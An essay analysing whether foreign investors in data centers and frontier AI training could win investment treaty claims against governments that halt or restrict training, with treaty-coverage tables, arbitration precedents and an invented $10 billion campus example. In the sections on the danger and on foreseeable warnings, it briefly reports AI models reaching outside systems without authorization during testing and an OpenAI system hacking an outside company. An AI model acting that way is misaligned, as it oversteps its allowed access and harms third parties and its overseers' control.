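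Three law firms expect foreign data center investors to bring treaty claims. Quinn Emanuel compares the boom with earlier ones in mining and renewable energy, where governments attracted capital and later changed the rules. WilmerHale expects claims over revoked permits and withdrawn incentives. White & Case's *Server wars*, published in 2025, warns of incentive cuts like those Spain and Italy made in renewable energy.

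All three firms represent investors and stand to gain if clients heed the warning. White & Case ends its alert by promoting its arbitration practice. The advice may still be sound, since checking treaty coverage before building costs an investor little. But these firms have little reason to dwell on why the wave of claims might never come.

None of the firms names a treaty claim filed over a data center. White & Case cites three arbitrations involving data centers, all between private parties: a dispute over a services contract with IBM, one over money held back after a company sale, and one over control of a joint venture in Guam. The closest example Quinn Emanuel gives is Huawei's claim against Sweden, which concerns telecommunications equipment. The firms would have had every reason to mention a public data center case. A confidential claim could exist, though, and the industry's disputes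 are still recent, whereas the first Spanish solar award came more than five years after the first cuts.

Many of the likely claimants have no usable treaty, which is a more serious problem for the forecast. Most of the local bans and lawsuits are in the United States, where developers are often American. No treaty lets British, German or Japanese companies bring an FET claim against the United States, and its agreement with Mexico and Canada now lets very few investors do so. Korean and Singaporean companies can claim, but only under clauses limited to the minimum standard of treatment.

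Ireland has no bilateral investment treaties in force, so an American company unable to get a grid connection in Dublin would normally have to rely on Irish courts, which awarded the mussel companies nothing. The United States also has no investment treaty with India, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, where American companies have announced some of their largest projects. Those companies could invest through a subsidiary in a country that has a treaty with the host state, if they set it up early enough. American investors in Chile and Singapore are covered by treaties, which again limit FET to the minimum standard.

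The forecast is more plausible for countries with many older treaties, and for investors, such as pension funds and lenders, from countries those treaties cover. Quinn Emanuel points out that some treaties also protect loans and bonds. Owners and lenders of different nationalities could therefore bring several claims over one halted project.

### Where the solar and mining cases fit

The Spanish cases are useful when a government withdraws a specific benefit that it granted for a fixed period. A data center operator with a 20-year tax agreement could cite them, and would have a stronger assurance than a solar owner who relied on a decree. Quinn Emanuel suggests that the Spanish investors who recovered were those who could show individual representations, but the awards were less consistent. Novenergia, for example, won without a commitment made to it individually.

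Applying those cases to data centers raises three difficulties. The first is that the Energy Charter Treaty covers investments in the energy sector, while a data center mainly consumes electricity. Its owner could not ordinarily bring a claim under that treaty, as the investors in the Spanish cases did, and would need another treaty, perhaps one with a narrower FET clause.

Many investment treaties exclude tax measures from the obligation of fair and equitable treatment, and several tribunals refused to consider Spain's 7 percent tax on electricity production for this reason. Governments have subsidized data centers largely through tax exemptions, so a company could have a clear promise and still be unable to enforce it under the treaty. Whether it can depends partly on the wording of the exclusion. An operator that also has a contract may be able to claim breach of that contract instead.

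A Spanish solar plant earned most of its income from the tariff, whereas a data center earns its income from customers. An operator that loses a tax exemption may make less money but usually still has a business, so it is more like the Italian solar owners than the Spanish ones. Losing a power supply is much worse, because the data center then cannot operate.

The mining cases resemble disputes over permits more closely. Mines and data centers both need approvals from several authorities, and local opposition can grow after the national government has encouraged a project. The best precedent is Bear Creek v. Peru (2017), which Quinn Emanuel cites. Peru had issued a decree allowing a Canadian company to develop a silver mine near the Bolivian border, where foreigners need special permission to hold mining rights. Peru revoked the decree after violent protests, and an ICSID tribunal held that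 the revocation was an indirect expropriation.

Bear Creek claimed more than $500 million and received about $18 million, roughly what it had spent. A data center developer that loses its permits before opening should likewise expect to recover roughly its costs. It may recover more if a customer has already signed a long lease, because the tribunal can then estimate income from the contract. Without a tenant, the tribunal would have to rely on forecasts of demand for AI computing many years ahead, which would be at least as speculative as forecasts of metal prices.

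A developer can also reduce its losses more easily than a miner can, because it can often build the data center in another county, while a miner can't move a gold deposit. Quinn Emanuel emphasizes that data centers are hard to move, which is true of the building, the substation and the grid connection. But the chips are a large part of the cost, and the owner can resell them or install them elsewhere. A tribunal would probably deduct from any damages what the owner saved or could reasonably have saved that way.

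Timing may be the greatest obstacle for new investors. According to Quinn Emanuel, more than fifty American localities had adopted moratoriums by June 2026, and local opposition blocked or stalled at least 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025. The firm cites these figures as a reason to obtain treaty protection, but a government's lawyers could use them, along with Methanex, to argue that the investor knew the risk.

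A specific assurance could still outweigh such general warnings. Developers investing now should therefore ask the authority that controls the permit or power supply what will happen to their project if the rules change, and get the answer in writing. If officials refuse to answer, developers would find it hard to argue later that they had been promised stability.

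## A government halt on frontier AI training

Frontier training means training the most capable general-purpose AI models, which takes very large amounts of computing power. The data centre and its power supply need the usual approvals, but the training itself generally does not. An investor whose project depends on frontier training therefore usually has no training permit to rely on and must base its claim on some other government promise.

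### What the law requires

As of December 2026, none of the main jurisdictions discussed below requires a license simply to train a model. They either rely on voluntary cooperation or impose duties to notify, report or assess risk, which leave developers free to start training without official approval.

| Jurisdiction | Duties on frontier developers | Government control over release |
|---|---|---|
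| United States, federal | No general duty, only a voluntary framework for early testing | Voluntary on paper, but officials have restricted particular models |
| California | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, send the state summaries of some risk assessments | None, but developers must publish a report on each new model |
| New York | Similar duties from January 1, 2027 | None |
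| European Union | Notify the Commission when a model passes, or is going to pass, a computing threshold, then assess and reduce serious risks | The Commission can demand that a provider restrict or withdraw a model |
| United Kingdom | No general AI statute, and the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement | None specific to frontier models |
| China | Rules on training data for services offered to the public | Security assessment and filing before the launch of public services that can influence opinion |

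The EU's threshold is 10^25 computing operations. A developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a training run will exceed it, but does not have to wait for an answer. China's 2023 rules on generative AI do not cover research that a company keeps from the public.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order states that nothing in the section on this framework authorizes mandatory licensing of the development or release of AI models.

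Officials soon went further than the order. That same month, Anthropic took two new models offline to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). At the administration's request, OpenAI then limited its new model to customers the administration had approved. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

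These restrictions limited who could use a finished model. Developers could still train the next one, so even formal approval to release a model would not be a promise about training its successor.

### Does silence count as an assurance?

Eftekhar (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitrations*, presents the investors' argument that a company investing where no AI law exists plans its business around the lack of regulation. On this argument, if the state later enacts strict rules, it may defeat the company's legitimate expectations and undermine the stability on which the investment depended. Eftekhar also observes that some governments have deliberately left AI unregulated to encourage innovation.

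Most tribunals would reject the argument in its simple form, as the tribunal in the snow crab case against Norway did. A deliberate policy of not regulating is somewhat better evidence than silence, because it shows that the government considered the matter and wanted the investment. But the next government can normally change that policy.

A 2023 US executive order required developers to report their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. An investor could argue that the government invited companies to build by revoking the order, but a government lawyer could reply that this history proves federal rules on training depend on who is president.

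Order 14409 contains language that both investors and the government could cite. It praises the industry and declares that the administration refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", but it also provides that it creates no right enforceable against the United States. That provision cannot cancel a treaty obligation, but the test from Total v. Argentina is how clearly the authorities meant to bind themselves, and the provision makes it clear that they did not.

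The sentence about licensing also limits only what agencies may do under one section of the order. It doesn't stop Congress from passing a licensing law or a president from issuing a different order.

### Encouragement, contracts and known uses

The White House has openly encouraged the industry. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also supported building data centers rapidly despite local concerns.

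This is a weak assurance because it names no site, period or legal rule. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord's text also says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. A company could hardly cite the accord as a promise that no binding rules would follow.

Reliance would be hard to prove too. Developers are building quickly because their rivals are, and many would have bought the same chips even if no politician had encouraged them. In its case against Colombia, Red Eagle lost its legitimate expectations argument partly because it had no evidence that official encouragement had affected its decisions. An AI company would need board papers or loan documents showing that a specific assurance led to a specific investment.

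A government contract can strengthen the developer's claim, depending on what the developer must deliver. If a ministry buys access to an existing model, it has promised nothing about the next one. If it orders a more capable model by a fixed date, a training ban would prevent the developer from performing the contract, putting it in a position like Windstream's.

The most promising basis for a claim may be computing capacity that a state helped build for a known use. A building permit for a data center covers only the building, not frontier training. But a government might sell the land, reserve the power and sign an agreement that describes the site as a place to train frontier models. An investor could then cite MTD v. Chile, where the state approved a project at a particular site even though its own planning policy did not allow it. The EU's planned gigafactories come close to this, because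 public money would help pay for sites meant for training very large models.

An agreement that describes a project's purpose does not necessarily promise that the purpose will stay lawful. The investor would be much safer with a clause setting out what happens if the state restricts training.

### What investors could see coming

Warnings about frontier training predate most of the sites built for it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking developers to pause their largest training runs for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. At the time, a tribunal might have treated the letter as general public concern, which gives an investor little indication of what a government will do.

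The warnings became much more specific in 2026. In July, after an OpenAI system hacked an outside company, House members introduced a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Days later, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

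Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a bill that would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and require developers to get its permission to work on advanced AI. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, adds that the department could change the threshold for "advanced" as the technology improves, and that the worst offenders would face 20 years in prison.

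In November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed letting the government block risky training. By early December, members of Congress had published three proposals that were more detailed than his. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would also let the government block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards. The draft SAFE AI Act is the most relevant to a training campus. It would let a federal body limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, or the "inputs to the development of frontier models", which would include computing power. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to begin.

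A tribunal should not give all of this evidence the same weight. The employees' letter and Amodei's proposal are not acts of government, so they are weak evidence of what the state will do, but better evidence of what the industry knew. A developer whose chief executive had asked for a power to block training could not plausibly claim surprise when the state adopted one. A pension fund that had only lent money for the building could more easily claim not to have followed the debate, although a tribunal would expect a lender of that size to have done so.

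Investors can fairly argue that these bills were unlikely to become law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that Congress was far from agreement and that Trump still opposed regulation. None of the bills had become law by early December. Congress considers many bills that never pass, and an investor that treated every one as likely law would build nothing. But Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and some of their members want a pause on advanced AI at the top of the agenda.

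The date of each commitment therefore matters a great deal. An investor that committed its money in 2024 could know that people feared the technology, while one that commits in December 2026 can read the text of the restriction. General encouragement would no longer be enough to support a claim by the later investor, but it may still have one if officials tell it specifically what would happen to its project under such a law.

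These bills are also mainly evidence about the United States. A tribunal hearing a claim against another host state would look first at that state's own debates, though a danger that crosses borders makes regulation easier to foresee everywhere.

### Would the danger justify a halt?

A government halting frontier training would argue that it was protecting the public, and it could cite some evidence from 2026. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models, running in test environments, reached outside systems without authorization, and that Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents that occurred during testing.

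The investor's best reply is that the state could have chosen a less harmful measure, such as testing each model before release. The incidents weaken this reply because they happened during testing. A rule that applies only from release may come too late if a model can cause harm earlier. But the state would still have to explain why closer supervision of training was not enough. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and an investor could cite that as a workable alternative to a ban.

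The state would also have to rely more on prediction than Uruguay did in the leading health case, which concerned a product whose harm scientists had measured for decades. A training ban concerns models that do not exist yet, so the state would have to reason from earlier models to later ones. Such evidence supports a pause better than a permanent ban, unless the earlier models had already caused serious harm.

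The state's defense would be weakest if it stopped foreign developers while a domestic company or its own laboratory continued the same kind of training, because it would have trouble showing that the danger was its real reason. A security exception in the treaty might still protect the state, especially if the exception is self-judging.

### Who could bring a claim

If the United States halted frontier training, leading American developers would have no treaty claim and would have to rely on the Constitution, federal statutes and their contracts.

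Foreign owners, shareholders and lenders might have a claim, but coverage is patchy for the countries most involved in AI.

| Investor from | Host state | Can the investor arbitrate an FET claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, France, Germany, Japan, the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia | United States | No |
| South Korea or Singapore | United States | Yes, limited to the minimum standard of treatment |
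| United States | Britain, France, Germany, Japan, India or the United Arab Emirates | No |
| United States | South Korea or Singapore | Yes, limited to the minimum standard of treatment |
| United Arab Emirates | Britain or France | Yes, under older treaties from the early 1990s |

The companies that train the most capable models therefore have few investment treaties they could use against the states that host most of the computing power. Emirati investment in British or French computing sites is better protected than American investment in the same countries. American companies could still restructure through a treaty country, but as proposals for a halt become more detailed, it gets harder to show that they did so before a dispute was foreseeable.

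The investment must also be in the host state's territory (see the cases collected in Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi, *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration*, 2026). In Bayview v. Mexico, the tribunal held that NAFTA did not protect investors whose investments were wholly in their own country, even if another country's measures harmed them. In Apotex v. United States, the tribunal held that a Canadian drug maker that made its products in Canada for sale in the United States was an exporter, not an investor.

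A campus easily meets this requirement. A foreign developer that only rents computing power in the host state over the internet is in a weaker position, since a tribunal may see it as a customer rather than an investor. Tribunals under the ICSID Convention also usually expect an investment to last for some time, and a single training run takes only months. A developer with a local subsidiary and a long lease on the machines would have a much better case.

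The territorial rule also matters because the state that stops the training may not be the host state. White & Case note that the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China and several other countries, and bars Americans from some investments in Chinese AI companies. If a campus abroad is idle because the United States won't allow chips to be exported to it, its owner cannot hold the host state responsible for that refusal. The owner normally cannot claim against the United States either, because it has no investment there.

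Technology investors have begun to use treaties to challenge abrupt restrictions. In June 2025 Canada, citing national security, ordered the Chinese camera maker Hikvision to stop operating in the country, and Hikvision has threatened a claim under Canada's treaty with China. Uber raised a claim against Colombia after Colombia prohibited ride-hailing. That case is closer to frontier training because a new business had grown before the rules caught up with it. But Lightfoot and colleagues found relatively few technology cases so far, and most do not concern new regulation.

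### Voluntary pauses and government pressure

A company that pauses training on its own has no claim, because a treaty protects it only against what the state does. The same is true if several developers agree among themselves to pause. Any complaint from shareholders is against their own company.

Informal government pressure to stop training can also support a treaty claim, because treaties do not usually require a formal order. NAFTA, for example, defined a "measure" to include any requirement or practice. An official's request is also an act of the state, even if it is not binding. The investor must still show that it stopped training because of the request, rather than by its own judgment, and that the pressure was unfair.

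The September accord is voluntary and created no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. In December the six companies accepted dates for parts of it, including hiring an external auditor by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), but the pledges remained voluntary. A company that later stopped a training run because its own auditor found a problem would struggle to argue that the government had halted the run.

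The June directive against Anthropic's models was plainly a state measure, because the company withdrew the models to comply. OpenAI's case two weeks later is harder to classify. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, describes a request to stagger the release, with the government approving access customer by customer. OpenAI agreed, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and it said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default.

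In July CNBC reported that the Trump administration was deciding who could use the newest models, while a White House official denied that it gave approvals for releases (reproduced in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). A tribunal would look past that denial to what happened when a company refused. A government request was close to an order if officials threatened to withdraw contracts, block exports or ban the model. But it would be hard to call companies' cooperation forced if another developer had refused and suffered nothing.

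States have had to pay for informal conduct. Quinn Emanuel cite LARAH v. Uruguay, where the tribunal held the state liable after it impaired a company's access to finance and organized a public campaign to discredit its managers. In Breyer, an English court held that a proposal alone could interfere with a company's property.

A developer that receives such a request should ask for it in writing, record what officials said would follow a refusal, and state that it is complying because of the request. Otherwise the government can later say that the company stopped because it agreed the model was dangerous. A company that had publicly campaigned for a pause would find this especially hard to rebut.

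### One campus and three kinds of halt

Suppose a foreign company spends $10 billion on a campus to train its own models. The treaty between its home state and the host state has an older autonomous FET clause. All the figures here are invented.

The company first spends $3 billion on land, buildings and a power supply, while no law or government statement addresses training. The responsible minister then writes that the company may use the campus for frontier training for ten years. The company spends another $5 billion, mainly on chips and the fast network that connects them. The government then announces a halt, and the company spends a further $2 billion before it takes effect.

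The halt could take three forms. Closing the site ends all computing there, and the company recovers $4 billion by selling the land and equipment. A training-only ban lets the campus run existing models and rent out computing power, but reduces its value by $2 billion. A six-month pause on training costs the company $300 million in income after it rents out what it can. The table divides this $300 million in proportion to spending.

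| Spending | Loss from closure | Loss from training-only ban | Loss from six-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion before the assurance | $2 billion | None | $90 million |
| $5 billion after the assurance | $3 billion | $1.5 billion | $150 million |
| $2 billion after the announcement | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $60 million |
| Total | $6 billion | $2 billion | $300 million |

The company's claim is strongest for the $5 billion it spent on chips, because the minister named the campus and the activity, and the company can show that it bought the chips afterward. Its arguable losses on that spending are therefore $3 billion, $1.5 billion or $150 million, depending on the form the halt takes.

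The company spent the first $3 billion before the letter existed, so it cannot have relied on the letter when it spent that money. If the state closes the site, the company can still claim expropriation, which does not require a promise, though the state would invoke its police powers. The company might also argue that it kept the site because of the letter. If it had turned down an offer of $2.5 billion for that reason, it would have lost $1.5 billion by staying, since it can still get $1 billion for the land and buildings.

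The company spent most of the last $2 billion at its own risk, as was true of spending after the moratorium in the German nuclear case. But when the company committed the money should matter more than when it paid. If $1.2 billion went on chips that the company had ordered after the letter and could not cancel, it could argue that this amount belongs with the $5 billion. That would add $600 million to the claim for a closure, $300 million for a training-only ban and $36 million for a pause.

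The wording of the letter matters as much as its date. If the minister had written only that the company could operate a data center, closing the data center would still break that assurance, but banning only training would not. The company would then have almost no FET claim for the $1.5 billion, even though its chips would have lost just as much value.

It also matters who bears the loss. Suppose the foreign company only owns the campus and leases it to an American developer, which must pay a fixed rent whatever it does there. Under a training-only ban the rent continues, so the owner, which the treaty protects, loses little, and the tenant bears most of the loss. If the host state has no treaty with the United States, nobody can bring a treaty claim for the tenant's loss.

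The closure would be the hardest measure for the state to defend. If the danger comes from training, stopping the training deals with it, and the state would need a separate reason to shut down ordinary computing on the same site. The training-only ban fits the danger much better. A tribunal might still find a breach because of the minister's letter, but the company would have to show that the state ignored its position, for example by refusing any transition for a training run already under way. Under a treaty limited to the minimum standard, the company would probably lose unless officials had acted in bad faith.

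The pause is the easiest to defend, particularly if the government says what it needs to learn and when it will decide. A six-month delay costs more in this industry than in gold mining, where the gold stays in the ground, because chips lose value and rivals abroad may continue. A tribunal would probably still treat one short, reasoned pause as an ordinary business risk. If the government kept renewing the pause without doing the promised safety work, the company could argue, as Windstream did successfully, that the state had left it in limbo. Its losses would also start to approach those from a permanent ban.
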